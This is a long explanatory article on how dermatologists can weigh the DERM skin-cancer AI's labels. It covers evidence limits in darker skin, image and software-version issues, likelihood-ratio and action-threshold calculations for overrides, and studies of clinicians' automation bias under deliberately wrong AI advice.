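A patient with a mole on the sole should see a dermatologist whichever label DERM gives, because trusting "benign" could mean missing a cancer. Setting aside a "melanoma" label loses very little, even though the software might still have detected something real, because the patient would see a dermatologist anyway.

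### Darker skin

DERM can be used on patients with dark skin, but Skin Analytics advises caution for Fitzpatrick types V and VI because it has mostly evaluated the software on types I to IV.

There is very little data on skin types V and VI. Of the 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis in the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 were recorded as type V or VI, and one of those was a cancer. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DERM-003, a trial in UK dermatology clinics, only 2.2% of patients had skin types IV to VI, and none of those with types V or VI had skin cancer. NICE's *Draft guidance* (2024) estimated that around 3% of all the data collected came from people with black or brown skin.

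The main reason is that skin cancer is rare in these patients. NICE heard that Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, and that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in White people.

The available data on missed cancers in darker skin look reassuring, but they are weak evidence because they include only a handful of cancers. DERM referred the one cancer in the Thomas study, a basal cell carcinoma, along with two pre-cancerous lesions. NICE also saw more recent company data in which DERM missed no cancers in people with skin types V and VI. Software that caught only half of all cancers would still have a 50% chance of catching the only cancer in a study. DERM would need to catch 59 out of 59 cancers in darker skin for researchers to be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them.

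The results for benign lesions are less reassuring. DERM cleared 39 of the 88 benign lesions in people with skin types V and VI, or 44%. Most of these patients' lesions went through the newer version, and the expected clearance rate was about 65%, based on the rates for all patients weighted by version and hospital. DERM may be more likely to send people with dark skin to a dermatologist unnecessarily, or these patients may have had different kinds of benign lesion.

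The exclusions also affect people with darker skin more because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, their melanomas are most likely to develop on the palms, on the soles or under the nails, where DERM can't be used. Excluded patients go to a dermatologist, so the rule protects them if staff apply it. But even a large study of eligible lesions would reveal little about the melanomas that people with darker skin most often get. These patients also tend to have more advanced melanoma at diagnosis, and a higher proportion of them die.

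A displayed confidence score wouldn't solve the problem. On the public images that Koole and colleagues used, the models were less uncertain about darker skin, apparently because the images of it included almost no cancers. The test set had three to six malignant lesions for each of skin types IV and V, and effectively none for type VI.

NICE's *Recommendations* therefore call for a healthcare professional to review lesions in people with black or brown skin while the company collects more evidence over three years. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) classes evidence of accuracy in skin types V and VI as essential, and the committee can't recommend DERM for routine use without it.

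Skin Analytics calls NICE's position "cautious but understandable" and says that no evidence suggests DERM underperforms in these patients. Its platform can automatically send patients with skin types V and VI to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, which it says affects about 2–4% of patients. This works only if someone has recorded the skin type. In Birmingham, where recording it was optional, it was missing for 63% of the lesions assessed by the older version of DERM and 35% of those assessed by the newer one.

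The company also argued to NICE that clinicians are themselves less accurate in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. It said that GPs and others wrongly refer a third of high-risk skin cancers to routine waiting lists, where patients may wait up to 12 months, and that Black and Asian patients end up on these lists more often than White patients.

This is a serious criticism of existing care, but a weak argument against the second read. Patients whom GPs send to a routine clinic never reach software that triages urgent referrals. And a reader who checks only benign labels can't add to the cancers DERM misses, because any wrong label she agrees with would have taken effect anyway. She can, however, wrongly reject a benign label and bring a patient in needlessly. The company's point is stronger when a clinician wants to reject a *suspicious* label in a patient with dark skin, because her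 lower accuracy could lead her to send home someone whose cancer DERM had flagged.

### New cameras and new software

An eligible patient's image can still differ from those the model was tested on. Skin Analytics requires approved phones and lenses, and tells staff to avoid immersion fluid, pen marks, stickers and rulers. Classifiers can pick up on such things. In the study by Koole and colleagues, almost all the lesions that the models most confidently classified as non-malignant had a measurement marker in the picture. It would be dangerous if the models had learned to associate markers with harmless lesions, because clinicians usually measure a lesion when it seems worth measuring. Koole and colleagues noticed the pattern by eye and didn't measure how strong it was.

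An image's background can also affect how a model performs. One hospital's images had a white background, while those from the other sources had black. Every method was least accurate on that hospital's images, and the best was right on 72% of them. When Koole and colleagues replaced the white with black in 16 images, all five methods became less uncertain, although other differences in the photography probably also contributed.

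Equipment mistakes also happen in real clinics. An audit in the study by Thomas and colleagues found that staff had taken a small number of pictures with an unapproved dermoscope.

A software update can change which images DERM accepts. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2024) for version 4 ruled out any image taken without a dermoscope. Version 5 accepts ordinary close-ups, alone or combined with a dermoscopic image. If a hospital submits both kinds but fewer than two close-ups pass the quality check, DERM uses the dermoscopic image alone. Two patients in the same clinic can therefore get the same label from different types of input.

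In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced European certification for DERM Zero, which assesses lesions from phone photographs without a dermoscope or a clinician's review. The user takes one photograph showing where the mole is and one close-up. Healthcare providers can offer the service in places such as pharmacies. It works on 33 phone models, including the iPhone 13 Pro but not the standard iPhone 13.

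The announcement promises "the same autonomous decisions" that DERM makes in the NHS, but the company's own instructions reserve the use of close-ups alone for patients who have no access to a dermoscope or whose lesion is too large for one. The company expects close-ups alone to give high sensitivity but lower specificity than dermoscopic pictures. Lower specificity would be a particular problem in a pharmacy if few customers' moles were cancers.

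The announcement mainly cites evidence about DERM in general. This includes a study comparing DERM with face-to-face dermatologists and the company's own monitoring data, in which DERM detected 98% of cancers. The announcement doesn't describe either as a test of phone-only photographs. It also mentions more than 230,000 NHS patients, but version 4 accepted only dermoscopic pictures, so much of that record can't show how well DERM works without them. Certification means that an outside body has accepted the company's evidence, but it doesn't give doctors a study they can examine themselves.

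Results from another classifier suggest that the switch from dermoscopic images to phone photographs should be tested separately. Shakir and colleagues developed a model on dermoscopic collections and tried it on phone photographs without retraining. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases of each diagnosis that the model finds with the share of its diagnoses that are right, fell from 74% to 55%. Its ranking of cases was less affected. This doesn't show that DERM Zero would do badly, because Skin Analytics designed it for phone pictures. In a convincing independent study, researchers would photograph the same lesions with and without a dermoscope, in the places where people will use DERM Zero, and establish by biopsy or follow-up which were cancers.

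### A check before reading the label

The dermatologist should check whether DERM's result applies to the patient and image before she looks at it, because seeing a reassuring label first could lead her to overlook a borderline exclusion. If the result doesn't apply, or she can't tell whether it does, she should assess the patient without it.

1. Is the patient at least 18, and is the concern skin cancer?
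2. Is the lesion somewhere other than a palm, a sole, the genitals, a mucosal surface, the eye or under a nail?
3. Is the lesion unbroken, never biopsied, and clear of hair, tattoos and scars?
4. Is the lump in the skin rather than underneath it?
5. Does the picture show the right lesion, whole and in focus, with no pen marks, stickers or ruler?
6. Did staff use approved equipment, and has somebody tested this software version on this type of image?

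She should also check the recorded skin type, because a patient with type V or VI needs a clinician's review before discharge even after passing all six checks.

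## Weighing the model's output against what the clinician knows

The mole on the woman's calf passes all six checks, so DERM's accuracy figures apply to it and the "benign" label deserves some weight. But the dermatologist also knows that the mole has darkened over three months and that the patient's brother had melanoma, and DERM used neither fact. These facts justify an override if they raise the risk of cancer enough to make it worth calling the patient in.

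### Adding new evidence to the label

The calculation uses odds, like the conversion between clinics with different prevalence:

odds of cancer now = odds of cancer after the label × likelihood ratio of the new evidence

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times as common a finding is in people with the disease as in people without it. If 40% of cancers and 10% of harmless lesions show a sign, its likelihood ratio is 4. The absence of the sign has a ratio too, 60% ÷ 90%, or 0.67. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio close to 1 barely changes it.

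About 0.38% of the lesions that DERM cleared in the table of 1,000 were cancers (2.3 of 617, before rounding), which is odds of 0.0038. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the odds to 0.0152, a risk of 1.5%.

### The risk that justifies an appointment

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the derivation. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to call a patient in.

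Let p be the probability of cancer. B is how much better off a patient with cancer is if the dermatologist calls her in instead of discharging her, and H is how much worse off a patient without cancer is for making the same trip. Both need a common unit, such as days of healthy life. Over many similar patients, calling them in brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

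p > 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, and it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm.

| Action threshold | Benefit ÷ harm | Likelihood ratio needed to override "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 99 | 2.7 |
| **3%** | 32 | 8.1 |
| **5%** | 19 | 14 |

Anyone who uses a 3% threshold is therefore treating the benefit of catching a cancer now as about 32 times the harm of a needless appointment. If the appointment would catch only 90% of cancers, the benefit, B, shrinks by a tenth and the threshold rises from 3% to 3.3%.

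Pauker and Kassirer extended the threshold model to tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). If the risk of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing, and in between she should test. For a mole, the appointment is the test and surgery is the treatment. A less burdensome test has a lower testing threshold, so a phone call or new photographs can be worthwhile when the risk is too low to justify a hospital visit.

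### Is 3% the right threshold?

B and H are hard to measure for a mole that software has cleared. The most obvious threshold to borrow is the 3% risk of cancer used in NICE's *Suspected cancer*, the guideline that GPs use to decide whom to refer urgently. NICE wanted to diagnose more cancers than it had under the previous guideline, in which few recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%. It says 3% was agreed after weighing this aim against the financial costs and clinical drawbacks. NICE's *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* later described the figure as consensus-based and pragmatic. *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an opinion article in Pulse Today, complained that nobody had presented a "cogent argument" for it.

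The 3% threshold is only an assumption here, because NICE chose it for people who come to a GP with symptoms, not for patients whom an AI has already cleared. NICE's skin recommendations don't state a percentage risk either. NICE tells GPs to refer a suspicious pigmented lesion that scores 3 or more on a checklist, and to consider urgent referral for a suspected basal cell carcinoma only if delay would be a particular concern, for example because of the lesion's site or size.

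One threshold can't suit every skin cancer, as the basal cell advice suggests. Finding a melanoma early is worth far more than finding a basal cell carcinoma early, so B is larger for melanoma and the threshold should be lower. If 3% is a reasonable working figure for skin cancer in general, a dermatologist worried about melanoma could easily defend 1%.

### How the patient's preferences change the threshold

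Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying H by a weight. They illustrate it with rivaroxaban, a blood thinner for people who have had a clot. By their figures, it prevents 81% of further clots but causes major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. Someone who thinks a major bleed is as bad as another clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. Most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold to 0.3%.

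The woman whose brother had melanoma may not mind a wasted trip. If she minds it half as much as a typical patient, the threshold falls from 3% to about 1.5%, and the likelihood ratio needed for an override falls from 8 to 4. For a frail patient who minds the trip twice as much as a typical patient, the threshold rises from 3% to 5.8%.

NICE expects clinicians to take patients' preferences and values into account, but those preferences and values can't settle the matter alone. An unneeded appointment also harms the person who would otherwise have had it, and the woman's indifference to a wasted trip doesn't reduce that harm.

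### Evidence strong enough to override "benign"

With a 3% threshold, the dermatologist needs new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, and the best-known warning signs may not provide it. *Melanocytic lesions ≤ 6mm*, a study of 481 small pigmented lesions in Brazil, found that 42.3% of the melanomas were new or had changed, compared with 39.9% of the other lesions. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which would raise the woman's risk from 0.38% to 0.40%.

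That probably understates the value of change in general. About a quarter of the Brazilian lesions were melanomas, so doctors had evidently selected them because they looked worrying, and recent change may have been one reason. Congdon and Davis (2023), in *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist*, stress the importance of change based on 1,184 melanomas. But a review of melanomas alone can't show how often harmless moles also change, so it gives no likelihood ratio.

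NICE uses a 7-point checklist for pigmented skin lesions. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. Walter, Prevost and colleagues (2013), in *Using the 7-point checklist as a diagnostic aid for pigmented skin lesions*, found that a cut-off of 4 worked slightly better in general practice than NICE's 3. The checklist may barely work on lesions that doctors have already chosen to biopsy. *Accuracy of SIAscopy for pigmented skin lesions encountered in primary care* reports an AUROC of 0.61 for 111 such lesions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.78, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

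A likelihood ratio for bleeding is harder to find. The version of the checklist published by MDedge counts crusting or bleeding as a minor sign, which suggests that doctors consider it weaker evidence than a change in size, shape or colour. Bleeding may matter more as a sign that the mole has an open surface, in which case DERM shouldn't have assessed it.

The most promising sign is the "ugly duckling", a mole that looks unlike the patient's other moles. In *The "ugly duckling" sign* (2008), at least two-thirds of the observers picked out each of the 5 melanomas as different, but this was true of only 3 of the 140 benign lesions. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 47, enough to raise the risk of melanoma from 0.38% to 15%. But the study included only 5 melanomas, and taking the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for both rates would cut the ratio to about 8. The observers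 were also looking at pictures rather than examining patients.

The sign has no strict definition. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* notes that it can mean a pink lesion among brown ones or a large one among small ones. Observers may still agree on it. In *Melanoma Detection by Non-Specialists*, an expert and a non-specialist gave the same answer for 96.9% of lesions. A dermatologist who reviews only pictures may need to ask for a wider photograph, since a close-up does not show the patient's other moles.

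Suppose the woman's mole does resemble its neighbours. If the dermatologist generously gives the darkening a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the brother's melanoma a ratio of 2, and assumes they are independent, the risk rises to 1.1%. That justifies an override at a threshold of 1% but not at 3%. Both ratios are guesses, and NICE would probably consider the second too high, because it found that age and smoking (for lung cancer) were the only risk factors in its evidence that significantly changed how well symptoms predict cancer.

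The 0.38% figure covers every type of skin cancer, but both of her reasons concern melanoma. If Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's figure of 99.96% is right, the risk of melanoma after a "benign" label is 0.04%, and her evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 25 to raise it to 1%. The case for overriding then depends on a threshold below 1% for melanoma or on stronger evidence, such as an ugly duckling.

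The dermatologist can also use the threshold to decide which questions are worth asking. A book from the National Academies Press describes an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at either figure gains nothing from the test. Likewise, the dermatologist doesn't need to look for a detail that could not move the risk across her threshold.

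### Evidence that has already counted

The 0.38% risk applies to people whom GPs have referred. If the woman's GP referred her because the mole had darkened, the darkening has already helped to put her in a group where 6% of lesions are cancer. A clinician who then raised the 0.38% by the full weight of the darkening would be counting it twice.

Suppose, as an invented example, that among people who haven't yet seen a GP, 60% of skin cancers have changed recently but only 20% of harmless moles have, a likelihood ratio of 3. GPs then refer mainly moles that have changed, so among referred patients the shares are 80% and 70%, which lowers the ratio to 1.14. If the model labels a changed mole "benign", a dermatologist who used the first ratio would put the risk of cancer at 1.1% instead of the correct 0.43%.

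Features visible in the dermoscopic picture cause the same problem. DERM has already analysed an irregular colour, for example, and still labelled the lesion "benign". Strictly, the dermatologist needs to know how much more common a sign is among the cancers *that DERM cleared* than among the harmless lesions it cleared. The published ratios come from other groups of lesions, so she has to judge how much of each one still applies.

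| Information | Where it may already have counted | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| **Irregular colour in the dermoscopic picture** | DERM analysed the picture | Little |
| **Darkening that the patient reported to her GP** | The GP may have referred her because of it | Little |
| **Darkening since the referral** | Nowhere | Its full weight |
| **A mole unlike the patient's others** | The GP may have noticed, but DERM doesn't compare moles | Most of its weight |
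| **A brother with melanoma** | The GP may have taken it into account | Some of its weight |

The dermatologist should read the referral letter before deciding how much weight to give the darkening. The darkening is much stronger evidence if the GP didn't know about it, or if the mole has kept darkening since the referral.

### When the dermatologist and the software make the same mistake

Suppose the dermatologist studies the dermoscopic picture and thinks it shows a melanoma. Her expertise adds new evidence, but she is looking at the same picture the software analyzed, so they may both misread it.

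Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, measured this overlap. They trained five types of neural network on a public collection of dermoscopic images and tested each image only on networks that had not trained on it. All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. If the networks' mistakes had been unrelated, all five would have misclassified about three of the same images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these hard images and 80 that all five networks had classified correctly.

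The dermatologists' diagnoses were right for 66.2% of the easy images but only 29.6% of the hard ones. Their majority verdict caught 90% of the melanomas in the easy set and 53% in the hard set. The share of other lesions that they correctly judged not to be melanoma fell from 87.5% to 65%. Poor photographs explain part of the overlap, but the analysis of the hard set left out images that the dermatologists considered too poor. Wrong labels in the collection could produce the same pattern, because everyone would seem to make the same mistake. They are probably not the main cause, because a laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 hard images whose labels Cino and colleagues could trace.

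These results roughly show how much a dermatologist's reading adds to a "benign" label. If the lesion is a melanoma, the software got it wrong, so the dermatologists' 53% detection rate for hard images applies. If the lesion is harmless, the software got it right, so their 12.5% false alarm rate for easy images applies. The likelihood ratio is 53 ÷ 12.5, or about 4.3. If the dermatologists had done equally well on both sets, it would have been 7.2.

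A ratio of 4.3 raises the risk from 0.38% to 1.6%. This is still below a 3% threshold, so the dermatologist's reading, though valuable, needs support from evidence outside the image. If she agrees that the lesion looks benign, the ratio is 0.53, so the risk only halves. Treating her reading as fully independent would have given a fall of almost 90%.

These ratios are approximate. The easy set had only ten melanomas, the figures describe a panel's verdict rather than one person's, and DERM may make different mistakes from the five networks. The ratios also don't measure how well clinicians judge a lesion after seeing the AI's answer, which experiments have tested directly.

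### Overriding "melanoma"

The same rule applies when the software flags a lesion as suspicious. In Birmingham, 10.7% of the lesions that the newer DERM version labelled "melanoma" were melanomas, or odds of 0.12. To bring the risk below 1%, the dermatologist needs reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.08. A feature that appeared in 60% of the harmless lesions with this label but only 5% of the melanomas would be just strong enough.

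The absence of a warning sign is usually much weaker evidence than its presence. In the Brazilian study, the likelihood ratio for a lesion that was neither new nor changed was 0.96, which would leave the risk above 10%. A mole that matches its neighbours is more reassuring, particularly in a patient whose moles all look odd, but a study with five melanomas is too small to show that the sign is reliable enough to rule out melanoma.

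A dermatologist's general impression that the picture doesn't look like melanoma may not be enough either. The figures from Cino and colleagues imply a ratio of about 0.11 if the harmless lesion is easy and 0.15 if it is hard, leaving a risk of 1.4% to 1.8%. This would be low enough for a 3% threshold, which requires a ratio of 0.26 or less, but not for a 1% threshold.

Dermatologists can still safely reject many "melanoma" labels, because the clear features of a seborrhoeic keratosis are far stronger evidence than a general impression. If the lesion has no such feature, the dermatologist should see the patient or arrange a biopsy. She must also rule out other cancers before discharging the patient, since a lesion labelled "melanoma" can turn out to be a squamous cell carcinoma.

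The threshold shouldn't depend on the software's output. If a 1% risk of melanoma is enough to keep a flagged patient on the pathway, it is also enough to recall a patient whose lesion the software labelled "benign".

### What unexplained unease is worth

Sometimes a dermatologist is uneasy about a mole and can't say why. Cancer Research UK advises doctors to use "clinical judgment or gut feeling" alongside the guidelines. Experienced clinicians may well notice patterns they can't describe, so their unease should carry some weight.

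The likelihood ratio of a dermatologist's unease depends on how often she feels it. Even if she is uneasy about every cancer that DERM clears, the ratio reaches 8 only if she is uneasy about no more than one in eight of the harmless lesions it clears. If she worries about a quarter of them, the ratio is at most 4. The unease of a colleague who rarely feels it may deserve more attention.

The closest published figure comes from the Brazilian study, where doctors' suspicion of melanoma before they used a dermoscope had a likelihood ratio of 1.13, which barely changes the odds of melanoma. But those lesions were small and hard to judge, and a suspicion that a doctor is willing to record is not quite the same as unease. A hospital could measure the likelihood ratio for unease by asking its readers to note any unease about cleared lesions and checking later which patients had cancer.

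Until then, unease is a good reason to look for evidence. The dermatologist can call the patient, ask for a photograph of the surrounding skin or repeat the images in a few weeks. If she finds something specific, she can weigh it like any other sign. Feeling comfortable about a lesion labelled "melanoma" is a much weaker reason to act, because that feeling would need a likelihood ratio of 0.08 to bring the risk below 1%.

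### Does a clinician owe reasons for an override?

Some philosophers think the burden of proof should fall on the clinician. Bjerring and Busch argue that she should normally defer to a system more accurate than she is, although her practical know-how may excuse an exception. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an AI that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They think it would be reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the developers probably trained and validated the system on the opinions of several experts.

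Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, reject deferring to AI as a general rule. They argue that researchers often overstate the accuracy of medical AI, and that a clinician has evidence the system lacks. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is afraid of bleeding. The doctor might settle on a shorter course of the drug, which gives the recommendation some weight without simply following it.

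They also criticise guidelines that let the human overrule the AI "when necessary" without explaining when that is. A doctor could use such a rule to reject a reliable algorithm merely because he dislikes algorithms. But their own conclusion has a similar problem. They advise against any standard protocol for disagreements, because the causes vary so much and both sides may be wrong. A dermatologist with forty cases to review still has to decide what to do with each, and she can't compromise on whether to discharge a patient, as the doctor in the example can by shortening a course of treatment.

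The odds calculation gives her more guidance, and it takes account of the best argument on each side. The system's accuracy sets the starting risk, so a "benign" label from a better system takes stronger evidence to override, but evidence the system lacked can still outweigh that label. The calculation can't settle disagreements about values, such as how a patient weighs a needless biopsy against a late diagnosis, but it shows where those values affect the decision.

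*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) recommends a standard way to document decisions that depart from the AI's advice. A useful note would name the new evidence and explain why neither the referral nor the picture had already accounted for it. But if only overrides need a note, agreeing becomes the easier choice. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as probable cancer. To reject the flag, the endocrinologist has to document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and could be legally liable if the AI was right.

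The doctor and the AI can also reach the same wrong answer, leaving the doctor more confident in it. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", and results from Cino and colleagues suggest it is a real danger with skin images. A hospital that asks dermatologists to explain their overrides should therefore also ask them to explain a sample of cases where they agreed with the AI's label.

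### Should disagreement trigger a second opinion?

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", which calls for a second doctor's opinion when an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility in a way that a doctor and an AI can't. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a second opinion takes time, which matters when a patient has a clot in the lung, and that the second doctor may simply add a third view. They also object that the rule doesn't examine cases where the doctor and the AI agree.

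Delay matters less with most moles, but the number of disagreements would be a serious problem. If the first dermatologist correctly recognised every false alarm in the table of 1,000 lesions, the rule would require 325 second opinions.

Overriding a "benign" label already leads to a second opinion, because the patient goes to a hospital dermatologist. The rule would be more useful for "melanoma" labels that the first dermatologist wants to reject without a clear sign that the lesion is harmless. A second reading of the same image may do little to settle the diagnosis, because the experts in the study by Cino and colleagues also agreed less with one another on the hard images. An examination in person is more useful, since the second dermatologist can feel the lesion, look at the patient's other moles and ask how the lesion has changed.

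## How well clinicians tell right from wrong AI advice

The dermatologists who read the hard images for Cino and colleagues gave their opinions without seeing an AI's answer. The dermatologist reviewing the mole on the woman's calf sees the AI's answer, "benign", before she opens the photographs, and it may affect how carefully she examines them.

### What an override rate leaves out

Clinicians can err by following AI advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite having enough evidence to reject it, leads people to follow wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice gets less attention, although it can do more harm when the software is usually right.

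Hospitals can easily count how often clinicians override the AI, but that count doesn't measure how often they accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Suppose two dermatologists each review 200 lesions that software has labelled "benign" or "suspicious", and 20 of the labels are wrong.

| | Overrides | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
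| **Dr A** | 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 196 |
| **Dr B** | 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 164 |

Dr A and Dr B each override 10% of the labels. Dr A corrects nearly all of the software's mistakes, while Dr B mostly rejects labels that were right. The hospital would get more correct decisions by accepting every label (180) than by having Dr B check them.

Overrides improve on the software's own accuracy only if they correct more labels than they spoil:

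w × (1 − a) > r × a

Here a is the share of labels that are right, w is the share of wrong labels that the clinician rejects, and r is the share of right labels that she rejects. If the software is right 90% of the time and she rejects half of its wrong labels, she must reject fewer than 5.6% of its right labels for her rejections to include more wrong labels than right ones.

The formula weights both errors equally. A 3% action threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless appointment, so for "benign" labels the left-hand side should be multiplied by 32. If 0.38% of lesions labeled benign are cancers, a dermatologist who caught half of those cancers could order needless appointments for about 6% of the harmless lesions before her overrides did more harm than good.

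To measure these errors, researchers need the right diagnosis and an opinion formed without the advice, either from the same clinician beforehand or from others who read the same images unaided. People and software misdiagnose some of the same lesions, so a clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given it anyway.

### Experiments with skin images

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The participants chose among seven diagnoses for each pigmented lesion, first unaided and then with some form of help. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw a neural network's probability for each diagnosis.

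The researchers then made the network give wrong advice in a test with 155 participants. Whenever it gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. The median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.3 points, and even the most experienced readers were vulnerable to the wrong advice.

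When readers disagreed with the network, they changed their diagnosis more often if the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than their diagnosis. They seldom kept their own diagnosis unless the network ranked it second or third. Relying on the probabilities this way is sensible only if they are calibrated.

When experts disagreed with the network's first choice, they changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% of the time if they were not. The confident experts gained nothing from the network's help, so Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who feel sure should ignore it. However, the study measured confidence by speed of response, and people presumably answer quickly when a lesion looks easy, so their suggestion may not suit a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole.

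Wrong advice did much less harm in a larger experiment, reported in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024). It tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors on photographs that mostly showed inflammatory-looking skin diseases rather than suspected cancers. The doctors typed up to three diagnoses, then saw one suggestion from a neural network, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first.

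The network was right only 47% of the time, but it raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care doctors. When its suggestion was wrong, accuracy in both groups fell by 1.2 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. Doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases.

That 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because the doctors usually had no correct diagnosis to give up. If the figure covers all cases with a wrong suggestion, dermatologists, who started out right 27% of the time, could have given up as many as 7% of their correct diagnoses. The doctors also learned the right answer after every image, so they could find out how often the suggestions were wrong, whereas a dermatologist who agrees to discharge a patient doesn't get that feedback.

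Dermatologists and primary-care doctors were both less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The network was about equally accurate on both, but its help widened the accuracy gap for primary-care doctors by 5 percentage points. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diagnoses they can rule out in dark skin. They found no significant widening among dermatologists, which gives some support for having specialists do the second read for patients with dark skin.

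*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model, PanDerm, raised 41 clinicians' accuracy on seven types of pigmented lesion from 69% to 80% overall, and from 69% to 83% for melanoma. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled gained 6.

PanDerm's own accuracy was 81%, and the clinicians it helped reached 80%. They could have done so by copying nearly every answer, or by correcting many of its mistakes while rejecting a slightly larger number of its right answers. A hospital can't tell which happened from the average, and would want to know before relying on those clinicians as a safety check.

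### Wrong advice in mammograms and brain scans

The largest drops in accuracy come from a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

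The experiment shows that experts can be badly misled, but it doesn't predict how often this happens in a clinic. The radiologists' answers had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products. The categories were also grades on a scale, so an answer one grade off presumably counted as an error.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy. Hospital clinicians read written cases and judged what had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

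Experience may sometimes fully protect readers from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, and the AI marked some normal vessels as suspicious. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Each group had only a few readers, so the study can't show that experienced readers are immune.

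Those false alarms resemble a wrong "melanoma" label, while a wrong "benign" label is more like a missing alarm. Sánchez also reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers faced missing alarms. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but the result is worrying for a hospital that relies on second readers to catch missed melanomas.

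People also defer to other people. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Advice from language models

DERM gives only a label, whereas a language model can also generate arguments for its diagnosis. In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

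A later trial reviewed by Sánchez tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions. The other could consult suggestions that contained serious, deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though they did not have to consult the model.

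*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and prompting the model to reason further didn't restore the benefit.

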